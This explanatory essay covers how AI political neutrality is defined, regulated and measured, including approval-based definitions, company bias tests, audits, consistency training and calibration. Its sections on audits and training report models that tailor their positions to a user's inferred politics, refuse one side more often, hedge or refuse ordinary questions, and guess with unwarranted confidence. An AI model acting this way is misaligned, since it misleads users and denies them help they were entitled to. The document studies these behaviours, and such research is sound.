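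Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the average approval that each side gives to answer $y$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The definition first discards any answer that another answer beats, meaning that one side likes the other answer more and the other side likes it at least as much. The remaining answers make up the *Pareto frontier*, $\mathcal{P}$. Among these, neither side's approval can rise without the other's falling. The neutral answer is then the one with the smallest gap:

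$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \left| s_1(y) - s_2(y) \right|.$$

Stray and colleagues call this *maximum equal approval*. Here is an example with invented numbers for five possible answers to a question about rent control:

| Answer | Tenants' approval | Landlords' approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for rent control | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Argues against rent control | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
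| Presents both cases, with a longer one for tenants | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Presents both cases equally | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Declines to answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but it is not on the frontier because both sides prefer an answer that presents both cases equally. Displeasing both sides equally is therefore not enough to make an answer neutral. None of the other four answers is better than another for both sides. Of those four, the equal presentation has the smallest gap, so it is the neutral answer by this definition.

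Researchers can find only the best answer among those they test. If someone wrote a sixth answer that scored 0.75 with both groups, it would replace the equal presentation as the best.

To try out the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 US political issues on which people's values differ, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. They took 200 prompts from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral questions to heated ones on either side. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, gave their default answers to every prompt. GPT-5.4 also wrote three more answers to each prompt: one for each side and a *balanced* answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The models wrote 1,600 answers in total.

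The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans. Each gave their own position on four of the issues. For each issue, they then read one randomly chosen answer, without knowing which model had written it, and said how much they approved of it. "Strongly disagree" counted as 0, "agree" as 0.75 and "strongly agree" as 1. The answers can be compared by their average scores across all 20 issues.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
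|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two sides' average approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5 percent. Both sides approved of a balanced answer less than one that took their side, but the difference was under 10 percent for each. The balanced answer was the neutral one by Stray and colleagues' definition on 60 percent of the issues, and no other type of answer was neutral on more than 15 percent.

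This result was not guaranteed, since one side might have distrusted AI more or thought the model had picked weak arguments for that side. It is encouraging for designers who fear that partisan users will abandon a balanced assistant, although a score of 0.68 is still slightly short of "agree".

Averaging across issues can also make a model look more even-handed than it is. Grok's default answers look almost perfectly even in the table, but they leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion and affirmative action, and conservative on others, such as deportation and taxing the wealthy, and these leans partly cancelled out. Grok's answers were on the frontier for only 5 percent of the issues, because both sides usually preferred some other answer.

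Balance also reduced approval much more on some subjects. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent on abortion when they read a balanced answer instead of one that took their side, and liberals' fell by 14 percent on moving money away from the police. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant complained that "There are not two sides of this coin" after reading a balanced answer on school vouchers.

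Participants also rated answers that took their own side as about as fair as balanced ones, with an average difference of at most 2 percent. Stray and colleagues treat this as more evidence that balance has little downside. It is also a reason to doubt individuals' judgments of whether an assistant is fair, because people apparently struggle to tell a balanced answer from one that agrees with them. Maximum equal approval partly avoids this problem because it also uses the other side's judgments.

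### Why approval isn't truth

Suppose the tenant and her landlord both wrongly believe that the city's rent rules cover new buildings. An answer that repeats their mistake could please both of them more than one that corrects it. An assistant that followed maximum equal approval would then give the false answer and fail the correction test.

Like preference training, the definition rewards answers that people like. When everyone gets the same answer and both sides must approve of it, a designer can't gain by flattering one side at the other's expense, but can still gain by flattering beliefs that both sides share.

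Stray and colleagues accept that approval is not the same as truth, and they limited their study to questions of values partly for this reason. They still expect the definition to favour accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, which should lower the scores of answers that contain them. This is plausible when the two sides disagree about a fact, but neither side will object to an error they share. The study measured approval and trust, and did not test whether participants' beliefs became more accurate.

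Other critics might object that treating two sides equally protects whichever one has more power. Stray and colleagues reply that their definition gives a small group the same weight as a large one, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. The first reply works for a minority of voters, though less well for tenants if they outnumber landlords but have less money and fewer lawyers. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that giving one side's approval more weight may sometimes be right.

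Some researchers measure which viewpoints an answer includes instead of how much people like it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues proposed one such measure, OvertonScore, and tested it with 1,208 participants. Stray and colleagues describe the score as the share of perspectives within the *Overton window* that appear in the answer. The Overton window is the range of views that a society treats as acceptable to discuss. If it contains five perspectives on rent control and an answer covers two, the answer scores 40 percent.

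Measuring coverage can reveal a missing perspective that measuring approval might not. Tenants and landlords could both be happy with an answer that ignores people who want to move to the city, because neither group includes those people. But adding a perspective always improves the coverage score, even if the answer becomes too long to read or a group approves of it less. An answer that mentions four views grudgingly and argues well for the fifth would also score well on a simple count. Neither coverage nor approval measures whether the included views are correct.

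Both approaches require somebody to decide which views belong in the answer. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule based on group size. Suppose we survey 1,000 people and want to represent four positions. Any group of at least 250 people whose views are close enough together would be entitled to representation. Since the quality of a group's arguments doesn't matter, a designer can't use the rule to exclude a popular view they dislike. However, the rule could also exclude a new and better idea that few people have heard of. People can come up with such ideas in conversation, but an assistant that only reported the views of existing groups would not.

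### The rules in force

Developers and governments need something they can apply to millions of conversations, so they have written rules. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI told its assistant to answer factual questions by emphasising the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally give context without taking a stance, but it should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

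OpenAI also told the assistant not to resort to "false neutrality" where there is no moral ambiguity. For example, the assistant should simply say yes if someone asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. OpenAI regarded refusing to discuss a polarising topic as an implicit endorsement of the status quo. The approved answer about Tiananmen Square describes the 1989 protests and massacre, and OpenAI classed both a refusal and a tourist's description of the square as violations.

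When a topic has several sides, the same rules call for the strongest arguments for each, with attention in proportion to the views' "level of acceptance and evidential support". Those two standards can conflict. If most people in a city believe that rent control increases construction and most studies find the opposite, the assistant, or whoever trains it, has to choose which standard to follow when dividing attention between the two views.

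OpenAI has since revised the document. An update on 18 August 2026 clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises in a user's question, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). On 29 October the company reorganised the guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

Anthropic draws a similar line in its constitution for Claude. It asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and, by default, not to volunteer its own opinion. This restraint applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so. Claude therefore doesn't have to treat every heated dispute as an open question, but Anthropic is left to judge who is reasonable and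 informed.

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that US federal agencies buy. *Truth-seeking* requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and to acknowledge uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* requires it to be a nonpartisan tool. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

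The word "intentionally" in the federal rule makes intent part of the test, so a latent bias that nobody wanted may not break that part of the rule. The exception for judgments that users can readily see allows less than OpenAI allowed businesses in 2025. In OpenAI's affirmative action example, the user neither asked for the slant nor could see the instruction behind it, so the same arrangement would appear to break the federal rule.

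In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order. He required them to write the principles into new contracts for language models and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. His instructions don't cover national security systems and expire after two years unless his office decides otherwise. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own guidance in May 2026, applying the requirement to all its new solicitations and orders for language models.

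Much of Vought's memo concerns paperwork. At a minimum, an agency must ask the seller for:

- the policy on acceptable uses of the model
- summaries of its training, known risks and test results
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask the seller about system prompts and content filters, how it tested for bias, and what it found. The agency can also ask what a reseller changed in the model and whether anyone modified it to comply with a foreign government's regulations. Agencies should avoid requiring sellers to disclose sensitive technical data such as the model's weights. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

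These documents could help an agency find a hidden instruction or a filter that affects only one side. They would be less useful for finding a slant that the model learned from its training text, unless the seller's tests detected it. The memo also sets no pass mark for neutrality and doesn't list the views that count as "ideological dogmas", although the order's title names one side's ideology as the problem. Each agency therefore has to decide whether an answer is partisan or merely accurate, and officials in a later administration could apply the same words differently.

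Each of these rules depends on a prior decision about which questions are settled. OpenAI's treatment of slavery shows why a designer can't leave that decision to public opinion. In the United States of 1850, slavery was a controversial issue on which people's values differed. Anyone who applied maximum equal approval then, and counted slaveholders as a side, would have had to look for an answer that slaveholders could approve of. Stray and colleagues would exclude some positions, such as incitement to imminent violence, but choosing what to exclude also requires a judgment about which positions deserve consideration.

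Leaving the decision to experts or developers creates the opposite risk, because they may declare a question settled when it isn't. Fisher and colleagues had to make this decision themselves in a small test. They turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions and decided that an assistant should answer them directly, a choice they describe as subjective. GPT-4o answered directly 65 percent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 69 percent of its answers (both models are now old). Whether someone would call Claude's answers neutral or false balance depends on whether they consider those rights open to dispute.

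## Can equal treatment of opposing views be measured and trained?

Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to help him write to the city council against rent control, and a tenant asks it for help writing in favour. We can check whether the assistant treats them equally by comparing the two letters, without deciding whether rent control works. If the landlord gets a page of confident argument and the tenant gets three cautious sentences and a reminder that economists disagree, the assistant has favoured the landlord.

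*Even-handedness* means giving matched requests from opposing sides equal help, care and scrutiny. It is easier to test than maximum equal approval because a second AI model can compare the answers, while maximum equal approval needs people from both sides to rate them. But somebody still has to choose which requests match and which differences between the answers count.

### The companies' own tests

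In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company described a test of about 500 prompts on 100 political and cultural topics, with wording that ranges from liberal to conservative. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models*, OpenAI looks for five faults in the answers:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- reinforcing the user's stance
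- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- favouring one side of an ambiguous topic
- refusing political questions without good reason

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less bias on this test than earlier models, and that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real responses showed political bias. The second figure is low partly because most questions people ask ChatGPT aren't about politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 1 percent of the political ones.

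Anthropic released its own test in November 2025 and let other developers use it. The test prompts a model for opposing positions on an issue, and a version of Claude grades whether the two answers are equally helpful. Two Claude models scored 95 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97 percent) and xAI's Grok 4 (96 percent) scored slightly higher, while GPT-5 (89 percent) and Meta's Llama 4 (66 percent) scored lower.

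OpenAI's test grades answers one at a time, so it can miss unequal treatment that Anthropic's would catch. For example, a cautious answer to a tenant may look reasonable until you see that the landlord's answer has no caveats. But in both tests, the model answers a single question from a user it knows nothing about. Timoneda points out that neither company has published a rule for how its model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

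### Why two audits disagree about ChatGPT

In June 2026, a Washington Post audit found that about 80 percent of ChatGPT's replies contained only left-leaning arguments. In October, an audit of about 148,000 texts on Swedish issues by Sweden's Chalmers University of Technology found GPT mostly balanced.

The Post's audit used 30-word answers, which could explain much of the disagreement between the two audits. Thirty words leave room for one or perhaps two arguments. A model might present both sides whenever it has the space, but put the left-leaning argument first eight times out of ten. If its answers were cut off after one argument, 80 percent would contain only a left-leaning argument, while its page-long answers would all contain both sides. The audits could therefore both be right about the same model, and the Post's result would matter more for people who read only the first sentence.

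The country could also matter. Support for publicly funded healthcare is a partisan position in the United States, but most Swedish parties take it for granted, so the same answer could be rated left-leaning in one audit and balanced in the other. Since the audits differ in both length and country, we can't tell from comparing them how much each contributed.

Other studies confirm that the format of a test affects its result. Barmettler (2026), whose work Timoneda summarises, found that most models lean left on political questionnaires but vote like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, using both multiple-choice questions and questions to be answered in up to 50 words. Among the seven open models, a model's answers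 in the two formats fell on the same side of an issue in only 70.6 percent of matched cases.

### Same question, different users

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also wrote each question in the vocabulary of one side and then the other, for example "undocumented migrants" and then "illegal immigrants". This reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of matched pairs for the open models and 4.2 percent for three closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Among the closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 percent of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite switched in at most 0.9 percent.

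The two phrases are not exact synonyms, because "illegal" carries a judgement. Slightly different answers might therefore be reasonable, but switching sides on the same policy is harder to defend.

In another part of the experiment, the models were given a short biography of the user before answering a neutrally worded survey question. Every model the researchers analysed moved toward the liberal position when the biography described a liberal and toward the conservative position when it described a conservative. The gap between a model's answers to the two ranged from 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 points for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education, which might have indicated their politics, had much smaller and inconsistent effects.

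The researchers left Gemini out of this analysis because it gave usable answers to only 59 percent of the biography prompts. It failed to answer conservatives more often than liberals, which is itself a form of unequal treatment that examining only the answers would miss.

Timoneda therefore counted refusals as results in the experiment with scripted users. Each user revealed a political identity over seven messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges decided whether each reply took a position and, if so, rated it from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). A reply that described both sides without endorsing a view counted as a refusal.

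| System | Replies on abortion that refused to take a position | Average position when it took one, from the least to the most pro-choice group of users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | moderate throughout |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | none |

GPT-5.5 told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strongly conservative users a compromise. Claude took positions mainly with strongly conservative users, but some of those positions were liberal and some conservative, so it favoured these users more by being willing to answer them than by agreeing with them. The ranges for DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok are less certain because they are based on the minority of replies that took a position.

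An average would hide nearly all of this. Let $a_u$ be the share of replies to user group $u$ that take a position, and $s_u$ the average position in those replies. If an auditor scores refusals at the midpoint and there are $n$ groups of equal size, the system's overall score is

$$\bar{s} = 5 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u} a_u\,(s_u - 5).$$

The score will be close to 5 if the system rarely takes a position, whatever it says when it does.

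Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found a change that an ordinary bias score would have mostly missed. In February 2026, Grok 3 leaned toward users on both sides, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives when it took a position. By July, Grok 4.3 no longer agreed with liberals, averaging between 3.9 and 4.7 with them, but it averaged 0.83 with strong conservatives. The overall averages were still close, at 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, with refusals scored at 5. Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended the change, and nobody can repeat the comparison because Grok 3 is no longer available.

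A refusal also doesn't undo what the assistant said earlier in the conversation. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda scored the replies before the question about abortion. In the last of these, DeepSeek averaged 2.92 with strong conservatives and 6.91 with strong liberals, although it later refused to take a position on most of the direct questions. Gemma refused every direct question but had leaned toward strong liberals while they were still describing their views. Grok also adjusted its answers on gun control to what users had said about abortion.

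### Unequal answers without opinions

A model can also treat two sides unequally without taking a position or having information about who the user is. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *covert political bias* for cases where a model takes no position but differs in its framing, caveats or effort between matched left-coded and right-coded topics. Even word order can create this bias. If a politician's speech was popular but contained dubious claims, a sentence that ends with the popularity leaves a better impression than one that ends with the claims.

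In their main example, they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Islam and then Christianity. It declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, offered a short critique of particular laws and movements, and reminded the user that Muslims are diverse. For Christianity, it listed harms under ten headings, from colonialism to hypocrisy, and attributed many of them to the religion itself. Each answer is defensible on its own.

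Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, built a test from 50 pairs like this one, including Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, socialism and capitalism, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked each model to explain how each topic is good, bad, right and wrong, using five phrasings, which gave 1,000 pairs of answers per model. An AI judge then produced two scores.

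*Sentiment consistency* measures whether the two answers in a pair use similar rhetoric. The judge reads them together and checks for 38 listed techniques, such as cherry-picking facts or demanding more proof from one side. It then rates the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. If every pair showed slight bias, the model would score 50 percent.

*Helpfulness consistency* measures whether the model does what the user asked. The judge grades each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful, and the score is the average. The name is a little misleading, because only the sentiment score compares the two sides directly. A model that helped fully with every left-coded topic and never with a right-coded one would score 50 percent on helpfulness consistency, the same as a model that helped partially with every topic.

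A model trained only for sentiment consistency could learn to hedge or refuse every time. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, came close to this. It scored 48.6 percent on sentiment, higher than any newer commercial model in the comparison, but only 24.4 percent on helpfulness. Training only for helpfulness could produce a model that argues enthusiastically for whatever the prompt suggests, without correcting any unevenness in its arguments. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.2 percent on helpfulness but only 34.7 percent on sentiment.

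Phan and colleagues argue that a model can do well on both scores only if it avoids both failures, though their scoring doesn't quite guarantee this. They expect a model that uncritically follows every prompt to score badly on sentiment because each of its answers would be manipulative. But they tell the judge to assess whether the two answers *differ*, and if a model attacked Islam and Christianity equally harshly, its answers wouldn't differ much.

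### Rewarding the middle

Phan and colleagues then used the two ideas to train Qwen3-14B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in a method they call *Political Consistency Training*. They took topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, had an AI model select about 500 with a clear left-right divide, and wrote 500 prompts for each goal.

Each helpfulness prompt is a question about how good or bad a particular position, policy or person is. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores the model's answer from 0 for a refusal to 5 for direct and thoughtful help. The reward ranges from −4 to 2, which penalizes the model for refusing or hedging.

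The prompts for sentiment just say "Tell me about" followed by the topic. Before training, the researchers had Gemini write two answers to each, one as a secret left-wing activist and one as a secret right-wing activist, both pretending to be neutral. During training, the judge places the model's answer on a scale from 1 (closer to the left-wing answer) to 5 (closer to the right-wing one), and separately scores its helpfulness from 0 to 2. The reward multiplies a number for balance by a number for helpfulness:

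| Answer to "Tell me about rent control" | Balance × helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced and informative | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted but informative | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but sits on the fence | 4 × 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted but informative | 1 × 3 | 3 |
| Useless | anything × 0 | 0 |

Because the researchers multiplied the scores for balance and usefulness, the model gets no credit for balance unless its answer is also of some use. If they had added the scores, a perfectly balanced but useless answer would have earned 4 + 0, as much as a strongly slanted but informative one at 1 + 3.

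The trained model improved a lot on both scores:

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
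| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

All the commercial models scored below 50 percent on sentiment, which means the judge rated them, on average, as more than slightly biased. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5 on both measures, and Grok 4.3 scored far lower than Grok 4.1 Fast.

The comparison somewhat favours the trained Qwen model. The judge that trained it and the judge that tested it used the same list of techniques, and "Tell me how good X is" appears in both the training prompts and the test. The other developers had not trained their models for this test. But the improvement doesn't depend on familiar phrasing, because the trained model's helpfulness score was just as high when the request was "Argue that X is good".

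Phan and colleagues also tried Anthropic's paired requests, which use quite different prompts. After training, Qwen's score rose from 82 to 98 percent, the highest of any model they tested. It also volunteered opposing views slightly more often (in 43 percent of answers, up from 39), so it had not learned to argue blindly for whatever the prompt asked. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90 percent on the same requests but only 39.3 percent on sentiment consistency, so a model can evidently help both sides and still write about them differently. Grok 4.3 scored 53 percent on the paired requests. Anthropic had reported 96 percent for Grok 4, but with a different judge.

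Simply telling a model to be fair worked less well. Phan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 with the system prompt about even-handedness that Anthropic gives Claude on its own website. Claude became more balanced, with its sentiment score rising from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but less helpful, with its helpfulness score falling from 64.3 to 52.4 percent.

The training also changed which policies the model preferred, although it was only supposed to change how the model wrote. The researchers asked models to choose between US policy proposals, then placed the models on a scale with simulated politicians, where Joe Biden was at −9.4 and the Republican Mitt Romney at +9.5. The training moved Qwen from −8.1 to −5.0. People who consider the original position a latent bias would welcome this, but others could say that rewarding the midpoint between two activists had just taught the model centrism.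 Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus. They suggest developers could instead aim for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of people who deliberate and recommend policy.

### AI models as judges

Nearly all of these results rely on an AI model to judge whether two answers are equal, and AI models have biases of their own. Phan and colleagues repeated their test with four judges from different companies. The trained Qwen model had the highest average with every judge, but its sentiment score was 61.5 percent when GPT-5.5 judged and 45.2 percent when DeepSeek did. Small differences between commercial models in the table mean little, because the top commercial model also changed with the judge. Of the six in this check, the best was GPT-5.5 when GPT-5.5 judged, Mistral when Claude judged, and DeepSeek when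 either DeepSeek or Gemini judged.

Judges can also disagree about what equal help is. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes regrading 250 prompts with GPT-5. The results differed most for Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. If the landlord got a persuasive letter and the tenant got a polite overview of the debate, a judge like this might rate the two answers as equally helpful.

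Agreement between judges is only weak evidence that they are right. Timoneda's two judges had a correlation of 0.92 with each other but 0.74 with a human coder. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that 7.8 to 20.5 percent of open models' written answers switched sides with the vocabulary, depending on the judge. The effect appeared with every judge, so we can be more confident that wording matters than about how much.

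Researchers can also measure slant by asking users. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive left-leaning slants in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. But individual users aren't reliable judges, since participants in a study by Stray and colleagues considered answers that took their own side about as fair as balanced ones.

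*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, which builds evaluations of AI systems, interviews experienced professionals about specific AI answers and turns their reasoning into written standards. A second group of experts labels answers by those standards, and Forum AI adjusts an AI judge until it reproduces the labels. On neutrality in news reporting, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The AI judge scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus on a different measure, where 1 means no false alarms and no missed cases.

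Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies can't credibly grade their own work, and an outside judge with published standards is an improvement on a company testing its own model. But the outside assessment is still a particular group's judgement about neutrality. When the experts can't agree even after a larger group has considered the case, the majority view becomes the standard. Forum AI also keeps its test questions secret, which prevents developers from training their models to pass but means outsiders can't check whether the questions favour one side.

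### Topics that don't match

A matched-pair test assumes that the two topics deserve the same treatment. Obama and Reagan were both two-term presidents with many admirers, so it seems reasonable to expect similar answers about them. Phan and colleagues also pair empathy with logic, Whole Foods with the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, and the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. If a model is harsher about Fuentes than about Piker, the difference could be covert bias or an accurate account of what the two men have said, and the score can't show which. People could also dispute the pairing of Islam with Christianity, since Muslims are a minority in the United States and an attack on their religion may do more harm there.

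Averaging over 50 pairs reduces the effect of one bad match, as long as the mistakes don't all favour the same side. It is hard to check whether they do, because anyone checking needs their own view of which topics are equivalent.

The two activists' answers used in training raise a similar problem. The researchers confirmed that almost all of Gemini's left-wing and right-wing answers were clearly different and leaned in the intended direction, but the answers may not have been equally extreme. If the right-wing answer about rent control was mild and the left-wing one was fierce, the midpoint between them would be left of centre, and the model would learn to treat that as balanced. Phan and colleagues accept that the trained model would inherit any such imbalance. They have not yet tried answers written by people.

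The pairs also come from American and Western politics. A test for Sweden would need other pairs, and in a country with five or six sizeable parties, a view may have no obvious opposite. Some disputes don't divide left from right. On rent control, current tenants may disagree with people who want to move to the city, even if they all vote for the same party. The method could be adapted, since it only requires two activists with opposing views, but a developer would first have to know about the dispute.

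Equal treatment is most likely to mislead when the evidence is unequal. Suppose one person asks for evidence that rent control helps current tenants stay in their homes, another asks for evidence that it increases construction, and the studies mostly support the first claim and contradict the second. An honest assistant would give the second person more caveats. A judge given only the two answers could label this "asymmetric skepticism", one of the 38 techniques on the list. The list also includes false balance, so a judge might recognise that the caveats were justified, but it would need knowledge of the housing research.

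This conflict between accuracy and symmetry may be common. Fulay and colleagues (2024) observed that training models to be truthful made them lean left. The facts that developers use for this training may be slanted, or the true answers to people's questions may not divide evenly between two parties. A developer who corrected the lean without knowing which explanation was right could make the model less accurate. Phan and colleagues say that their training changes only contested framing and not consensus positions, but none of their main results measures whether the model's claims became more or less true.

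Timoneda dealt with this by setting a separate target for each topic before collecting any data. For abortion it was the middle of the scale, and for climate change it was the scientific consensus, which scored 10. Grok 4.3 averaged 9.64 on climate change when it knew nothing about the user, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. In about a quarter of its replies to sceptics, it said the warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. If Grok had also overstated the danger when talking to people who were already worried, it might have passed a test of even-handedness that only compared the two sides.

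## Does stating uncertainty accurately prevent steering?

A test of even-handedness can show that an assistant added more caveats to a landlord's argument than to a tenant's, but not whether the landlord's argument needed them. For questions of fact, measuring calibration can help, because it compares how sure an assistant sounds with how often it is right. A tenant with a well-calibrated assistant would know which claims about rent control to rely on and which to check. She would be less likely to end up confidently wrong, but a designer could still steer her by choosing which accurate claims she hears.

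### Ten claims at 80 percent

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain calibration with a weather forecaster, following the statistician Philip Dawid. She is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when she gives a 30 percent chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage she uses. For an assistant, let $p$ be its stated confidence in a claim, and let $y$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Calibration means that

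$$P(y = 1 \mid p = t) = t \quad \text{for every confidence level } t.$$

Suppose an assistant makes ten claims about rent control, each with 80% confidence. If it is calibrated, we should expect eight of them to be true. But ten claims are far too few to test this. If the claims are independent, a perfectly calibrated assistant gets exactly eight right only 30% of the time, and five or fewer about 3% of the time. Researchers therefore collect many claims and group them by stated confidence. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

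An assistant can be calibrated and useless. If half the claims in a set are true, it can say "50%" about every one of them. The *Brier score* avoids this problem by averaging $(p - y)^2$ over all the claims, so that lower scores are better. If eight of the ten claims are true, an assistant that said 80% scores

$$\frac{8 \times 0.2^2 + 2 \times 0.8^2}{10} = 0.16.$$

If it had said 100% or 60%, it would have scored 0.20. In general, if a claim has a chance $q$ of being true, the expected score is

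$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The assistant can change only the first term, which is smallest when $p = q$, so its best strategy is to report its honest probability. A score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. The second term shrinks as $q$ approaches 0 or 1, so an assistant that knows more also gets a better Brier score.

### Why models guess

Most tests of AI models don't use a proper scoring rule. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

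Kalai and colleagues blame this partly on how developers grade models. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, then a guess with probability $q$ of being right earns $q$ points on average, which beats "I don't know" however small $q$ is. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

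They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A guess is then worth

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering.

If an assistant sounds certain because its developer wanted to rank high on a leaderboard, that aim can also make the tenant more certain about rent control, even if nobody cared what she thought about it.

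### What preference training does to confidence

Pretraining uses a proper scoring rule. The model loses $-\log p$ points, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so it scores best only when its probabilities match the real frequencies. We would therefore expect a pretrained model to be fairly well calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report" found that the probabilities the pretrained model gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often they were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning.

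Raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and the reward model can learn this preference just as it can learn to favour agreement. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) asked models from before and after preference training to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The trained versions gave higher ratings and were more overconfident.

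But the GPT-4 result concerns probabilities inside the model, and users normally see only its words. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that the percentages a model states after preference training can be better calibrated than its internal probabilities, although they are still too high. So the stated percentages can still be useful even when preference training has made the internal probabilities less reliable.

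### How well calibrated are recent models?

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models were 88 percent confident in their answers and 79 percent correct. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

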